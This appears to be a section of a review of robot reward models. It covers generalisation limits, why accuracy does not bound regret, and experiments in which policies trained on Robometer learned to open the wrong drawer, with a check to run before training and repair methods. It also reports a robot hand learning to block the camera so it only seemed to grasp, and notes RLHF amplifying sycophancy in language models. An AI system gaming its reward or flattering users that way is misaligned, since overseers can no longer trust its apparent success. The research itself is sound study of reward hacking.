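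### Varying the distance from the training data

RRM-Bench-1K shows that models make mistakes when the motion in a video or the time elapsed doesn't match how much of the task is complete. It doesn't show that unfamiliarity makes these mistakes worse, because the researchers did not sort the videos by how much they differed from each model's training data. Xu and colleagues claim that recent visual reward models tend to memorise particular distributions of pixels. Testing this claim requires changing one thing at a time, such as the camera or the room, and measuring how the error changes.

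Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for camera angles in *AnyviewMeter*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer on each of four simulated tasks, using cameras within 90 degrees either side of a central direction. They then tested each copy, along with the original Robometer, using cameras inside and far outside that range. The table gives the average error in predicted progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

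| Task | Original, inside range | Original, far outside | Fine-tuned, inside range | Fine-tuned, far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.163 |
| Insert a peg | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.112 |
| Pick up a cube | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Stack cubes | 0.284 | 0.295 | 0.140 | 0.135 |

For pushing and inserting, the fine-tuned models' error roughly doubled at unfamiliar angles. The original model's error hardly changed, so those angles were not much harder, and most of the increase must come from how far the angles were from the fine-tuning data. But the error did not increase for picking up or stacking, and the fine-tuned models did better than the original everywhere. Memorising viewpoints is therefore a problem for some tasks, but it doesn't explain everything the models learned.

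With a second, fixed camera and information about where both cameras were, the error far outside the range fell to between 0.03 and 0.05 on all four tasks. Some of that reduction comes just from having another view.

RoboValue varies the scene and the robot separately while keeping the goals the same. Seven of its models received one demonstration of each task, recorded with the standard robot in the standard setting. Accuracy is how often a successful attempt ends with a higher score than a failed one. New lighting, clutter and backgrounds lowered accuracy for all seven models, by 4 to 12 percentage points. With a new robot, the change ranged from a 2-point loss to a 7-point gain.

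The new scenes may also have been harder to judge. Three of the models were tested both with and without a demonstration, which helps to separate the two effects. ProcVLM's accuracy fell from 83.0% in the standard setting to 72.5% in the new scenes with a demonstration, and from 62.2% to 55.7% without one. The other two models also lost more accuracy when they had a demonstration. Part of what the models learned from it was evidently specific to the original scene, although all three still did better with it.

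A similar check applies to *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model called PRIMO R1 to reason about a video before estimating progress. PRIMO R1's average error was 12 to 15 percentage points in the three environments it had trained on and 21 on an unfamiliar humanoid robot in factories and service settings. Most of that difference could come from harder videos rather than unfamiliarity, because the general model PRIMO R1 started from also did worse on the humanoid, by about 6 points compared with about 8 for PRIMO R1. However, PRIMO R1's error grew by more in proportion.

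There is less evidence on unfamiliar objects. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), the familiar task was to put a green bell pepper on a plate, and the unfamiliar one was to do the same with garlic. A reward network that had not trained on the new scene gave meaningless rewards for a successful rollout, and a reward based on embeddings also got worse. A reward from a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, still worked. The paper shows this comparison for only one successful rollout.

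None of these experiments moves the goal itself away from the training data in measured steps. The closest is *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which tests Robometer on about 10,000 rollouts from each of four groups of tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Robometer recognised success almost perfectly on the group that varies the objects, but was less accurate on the groups that vary the layout or require long sequences of steps. The paper suggests that Robometer's training included data similar to the first group. That would fit the idea that familiar goals hide a model's errors, but long tasks may also be harder for a model that reads only a few frames.

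## Whether the scores hold up when a policy is trained on them

A benchmark tests a reward model on previously collected rollouts. During training, the policy generates new rollouts and is updated to score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of failure, training can make that failure more common.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot hand that had to grasp an object while a person watching through a single camera judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Testing the person's judgments on ordinary grasping attempts would probably not have revealed this weakness, because few of those attempts end with the hand in that position.

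*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, explains that how much such a weakness matters depends on how the scores are used. Errors tend to average out when engineers use the scores to select from existing recordings, but when a policy trains on the scores, one rare kind of rollout that scores too high can make them useless. The survey noted in September 2026 that researchers had measured this effect in language models but not yet in robots. Luo and colleagues published a measurement in robots the following month.

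### Why a low error is not enough

Regret is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the policy that training produces. Luo and colleagues summarise *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a reward model's low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 test rollouts correctly but gives a score of 1 instead of 0 to the other, in which the arm hides a closed drawer from the camera. Its average error is 0.001. A policy that learns to hide the drawer every time gets a perfect score but never opens the drawer, so its regret is as large as possible.

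A simple bound shows what the test left out. If $R$ is the true reward of a rollout, $\hat R$ is the learned one, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that maximises $\hat R$, then

$$\text{regret} \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[|\hat R - R|\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[|\hat R - R|\big]$$

Both errors are averages over rollouts of policies that don't exist yet when the test takes place. The test error bounds them only if the test data cover what those policies do. If every kind of rollout is at most twice as common under $\hat\pi$ as in the test data, the error on $\hat\pi$'s rollouts is at most twice the test error. In the example, rollouts that hide the drawer are 1,000 times as common under the policy as in the test data, so the bound guarantees nothing.

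### Evidence that accuracy carries over

More accurate reward models often produce better policies. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks before they built RoboReward. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training and included the general model it started from. They measured each version's error on held-out rollouts, then used each version to train policies until the policies stopped improving. Reward model accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83.

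That is a strong relationship, but the test was fairly easy. The versions ranged from untrained to fully trained, which tends to produce a high correlation. All but the starting model had trained on the same kind of simulated rollouts used in the test. The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions over several steps. Training left the network unchanged and altered only the choice of noise, which limited how far the robot could depart from what it had learned from demonstrations.

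*Robometer* reports a similar pattern on two unfamiliar simulated tasks. The comparisons and failed rollouts that improved its rankings also made policies learn faster. Policies trained with the full version needed a quarter to a half as much practice as policies rewarded only for success. But the developers chose tasks on which the success-only policies eventually succeed nearly 100% of the time, so the experiment measures learning speed and gives little evidence about whether a policy can exploit the score.

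*Grana* (2026) introduces another robot reward model and compares it with others by training policies on recorded rollouts of two held-out tasks. Among four sources of reward, those with lower error on a separate set of 50 tasks led to equal or higher policy success on both held-out tasks. With Grana's scores, the robot inserted a star-shaped piece in 65.0% of 20 trials and moved tubes to a rack in 66.7% of 12. The best alternatives reached 50.0% and 41.7%, which is three fewer successes on each task. Because the policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, they could not collect new rollouts that scored too high.

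Scores can become more accurate during training. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), a progress score separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.874 on the starting policy's rollouts and 0.950 on the trained policy's. However, training had raised the success rate only from 55.6% to 58.9%, and training on the simulator's true reward raised it only to 60.7%. The policy changed so little that this is a weak test of whether a policy would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

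Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely the scores are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which studies language models, proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the higher level can improve true reward much more slowly than one at the lower level. The slower model scores the starting policy's outputs too close together. Suppose one model scores three rollouts 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both rank the rollouts the same way, but the first gives the policy a much weaker training signal.

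### Opening the wrong drawer

All these experiments measured success rates. Luo and colleagues also counted one kind of failure, and found that it can become more common while the success rate rises.

The simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. A rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further and didn't open the middle one far enough. These counts came from the simulator, so they didn't depend on any reward model.

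The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then adjusted the whole network that generates actions, about 252 million parameters, over 5,040 practice rollouts, with a reward at the end of each. The table shows how the rates changed, in percentage points, on 512 test starts.

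| Reward used in training | Task success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's true measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

When trained on Robometer's scores, the robot learned to open the wrong drawer about as quickly as the right one. The success rate alone did not reveal this and made Robometer appear to be working.

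The effect is unlikely to be chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, while under the true reward they changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points. Three more runs with each reward showed the same difference. Robometer's published recipe, which also rewards progress and stops an attempt once the success probability passes 0.6, might have helped. But in rollouts from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures reached that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

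Luo and colleagues then ran policies from this experiment, without further training, on a physical robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Task success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. This is good evidence that the bad behaviour persists on a real robot. All the training took place in simulation, so the result doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on images from a real camera.

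### How an accurate model can miss this

Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's rollouts was, as mentioned earlier, 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. The first number is a weighted average that includes the second:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N$$

Here $A_W$ is the AUROC against wrong-object failures, $A_N$ is the AUROC against all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The wrong object was involved in 72 of the 424 failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. $A_W$ is 0.539. $A_N$ is much higher, at 0.914, because most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, it would still have been about 0.76.

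Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer took account of the drawer named in the instruction by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to almost zero. When it was to open the top drawer, rollouts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer therefore recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake.

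### Which outcomes training makes more common

Wrong-object failures became more common, even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes, because they were mostly being compared with much worse rollouts.

Suppose training maximises the average reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ over the new policy's rollouts $\tau$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total, so $r(\tau) - \beta \log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ must be the same for every rollout. Solving for $\pi$ gives

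$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The strength of training is $1/\beta$.

The table illustrates this effect with the drawer results. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures. The mean over all rollouts was 0.32, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for other failures. The table uses a strength of 1 and assumes for simplicity that every rollout scores exactly the mean of its class.

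| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

The new shares are the products divided by their total, 1.408. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. At a strength of 2, the same calculation gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures. The real policies ended at about 27% and 25%.

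In general, for an outcome $c$ with share $p(c)$, the effect of a slight increase in strength from zero is

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

so an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of all rollouts. A wrong-object failure doesn't need to outscore a success. It only has to outscore the average attempt, which is easy when most attempts achieve nothing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the same condition for language models trained on human preferences, where the unwanted behaviour is agreeing with users who are wrong.

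The formula only approximates the actual training, which limited the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty. It can also only change how common the starting policy's behaviours are, while real training can produce new ones. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation with the individual scores of all 512 starting rollouts, and chose the strength that matched the measured gain in reward. It predicted increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2, so the prediction was close for success but too low for wrong-object failures.

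The second drawer study, which used a different starting policy and layout, compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts from the same starts, one before and one after training on Robometer. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

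This rule may also explain why results with the same reward model differ. *Robometer* reports that a physical robot trained on its scores learned to avoid moving the wrong object. That would be expected if those mistakes scored below the robot's other attempts in the same scene, but the paper does not give the scores needed to check.

### When success falls

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy gains score in ways the designer did not want. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), true reward commonly rises at first as a policy trains on an imperfect reward, and then falls. Gumbsch and colleagues got a worse result with an uncorrected prompt, in which the reward rose but the policy never completed the task.

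Success fell when Luo and colleagues trained harder in a more restricted setting. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into the policy. In one drawer run, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

The exponential formula covers this case too. As training strength increases, the very highest scores matter more than the averages. In the second drawer study, 13 of the 16 rollouts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures. Strong training therefore replaces both successes and poor attempts, mostly with wrong-object failures.

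One remedy is to stop training early, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this can also lose true reward. It would not have solved the drawer problem either. In the second study, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 after a quarter of the training. By the end, they had risen by 8.4 and 3.8 points. Both rose at every checkpoint, so stopping earlier would have reduced wrong-object failures only by giving up some of the gain in success.

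Another remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports this with a traffic simulation in which a policy exploited its reward by stopping cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Penalising unfamiliar behaviour makes sense there, but less so in the drawer task, where the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one rollout out of seven.

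The usual definition of reward hacking can miss the problem as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than that of the reference policy. The main drawer policies opened the wrong drawer much more often than before, but they also succeeded more often, so they don't qualify if the true reward is task success.

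### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues made predictions about a second simulated task, because an explanation found after seeing the results of one experiment is not very convincing. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either almost the same red or clearly blue.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and colour had little effect. When it stacked the decoy, it was therefore usually in place of the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. With a near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. With a blue decoy, Robometer mostly detected the wrong colour.

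This led to three predictions. Training should increase wrong-object stacks when a near-red decoy was in the second position, but not when the two cubes were swapped. It also should not increase them when the target was in the first position and training mixed near-red and blue decoys, because the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours and the low scores for blue decoys would push that choice towards the target.

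All three predictions were correct. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two, where task success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the true reward removed wrong-object stacks in every arrangement. The third result suggests that more varied distractors can sometimes protect a policy from a flaw in its reward, though it comes from only one such mixture.

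Across a larger set of experiments with the selector, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs, including all five drawer runs with Robometer and all four stacking runs with LIV and a blue decoy. They clearly increased in none of LIV's six drawer runs. For Robometer's drawer runs, the difference between a failure's mean score and the overall mean predicted the change well (a correlation of 0.80), while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures barely predicted it (0.10).

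### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy, typically a few hundred times.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

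The competing rollouts are all the policy's attempts for the drawer, but only the successful stacks for stacking. The table shows six of the nine cases in which Luo and colleagues applied the check.

| Case | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing rollouts | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
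| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer study, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy, target in first position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy, target in second position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine cases, and seven of the predictions were made before training. It needed between 120 and 512 labelled rollouts, far fewer than the 5,040 in a single training run, so a person could label them by watching videos. It also works on real images. On videos of the physical robot's attempts before training, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

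The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. With Robometer as the reward, the gap between the two means was larger in the second drawer study than in the first, yet wrong-object failures grew much less. The result also depends on which competing rollouts are chosen. In the last row of the table, a comparison with all attempts (a mean of 0.34) would have raised a false alarm. The engineer also has to anticipate the failure, because a mistake that nobody has labelled as a separate class is counted under "other failures".

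The evidence so far covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The physical trials used only the drawer. The nine cases share starting policies and scenes, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate tasks would be.

### Repairing the reward

Luo and colleagues found a way to repair a reward that fails the check. It needs no labels, but it does need a simulator. After each rollout, a program uses the simulator's record of every scored frame to return all objects that the instruction does not name to their starting positions, then redraws the images. Robometer scores the new images with the same instruction. If the robot opened the upper drawer and the instruction does not name it, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it.

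On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes stayed at about 0.6. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half as often as those trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

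They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 rollouts, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far.

Re-rendering is less widely useful than these results might suggest. It requires a simulator state to restore, which a robot learning in a real kitchen doesn't have. In simulation, an engineer who can track every object can often write a test for success directly, as the researchers did for both tasks. Re-rendering would therefore save work mainly when a simulator contains many tasks and nobody has written those tests. It could also go wrong when the robot must first move an object that the goal doesn't name. If a mug blocks the drawer, putting the mug back in the final image could produce an impossible scene.

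Luo and colleagues also got good results from a reward model for the single task, a simple classifier trained on 384 drawer rollouts using the simulator's labels and features from the policy's cameras. In the second drawer study, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, while Robometer raised success by 8.4 points. Multiplying the two scores gave no measurable improvement over the classifier alone. Most of the 384 rollouts came from policies that had already trained on some reward, including a learned one, so the classifier had seen the kinds of mistakes such training produces. This is also the idea behind VICE.

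Luo and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives to the training data for general reward models. These are examples that look like success but fail the stated goal, which here means showing the right action on the wrong object. RoboReward's training data already included some such mismatches, because the instructions that Lee and colleagues generated for the lowest grade could name an object the robot had not handled. RoboReward 8B still gave successes and wrong-drawer rollouts the same mean score, 0.95. The new examples may need to focus on objects that look alike and differ only in position, such as two drawers in the same cabinet.
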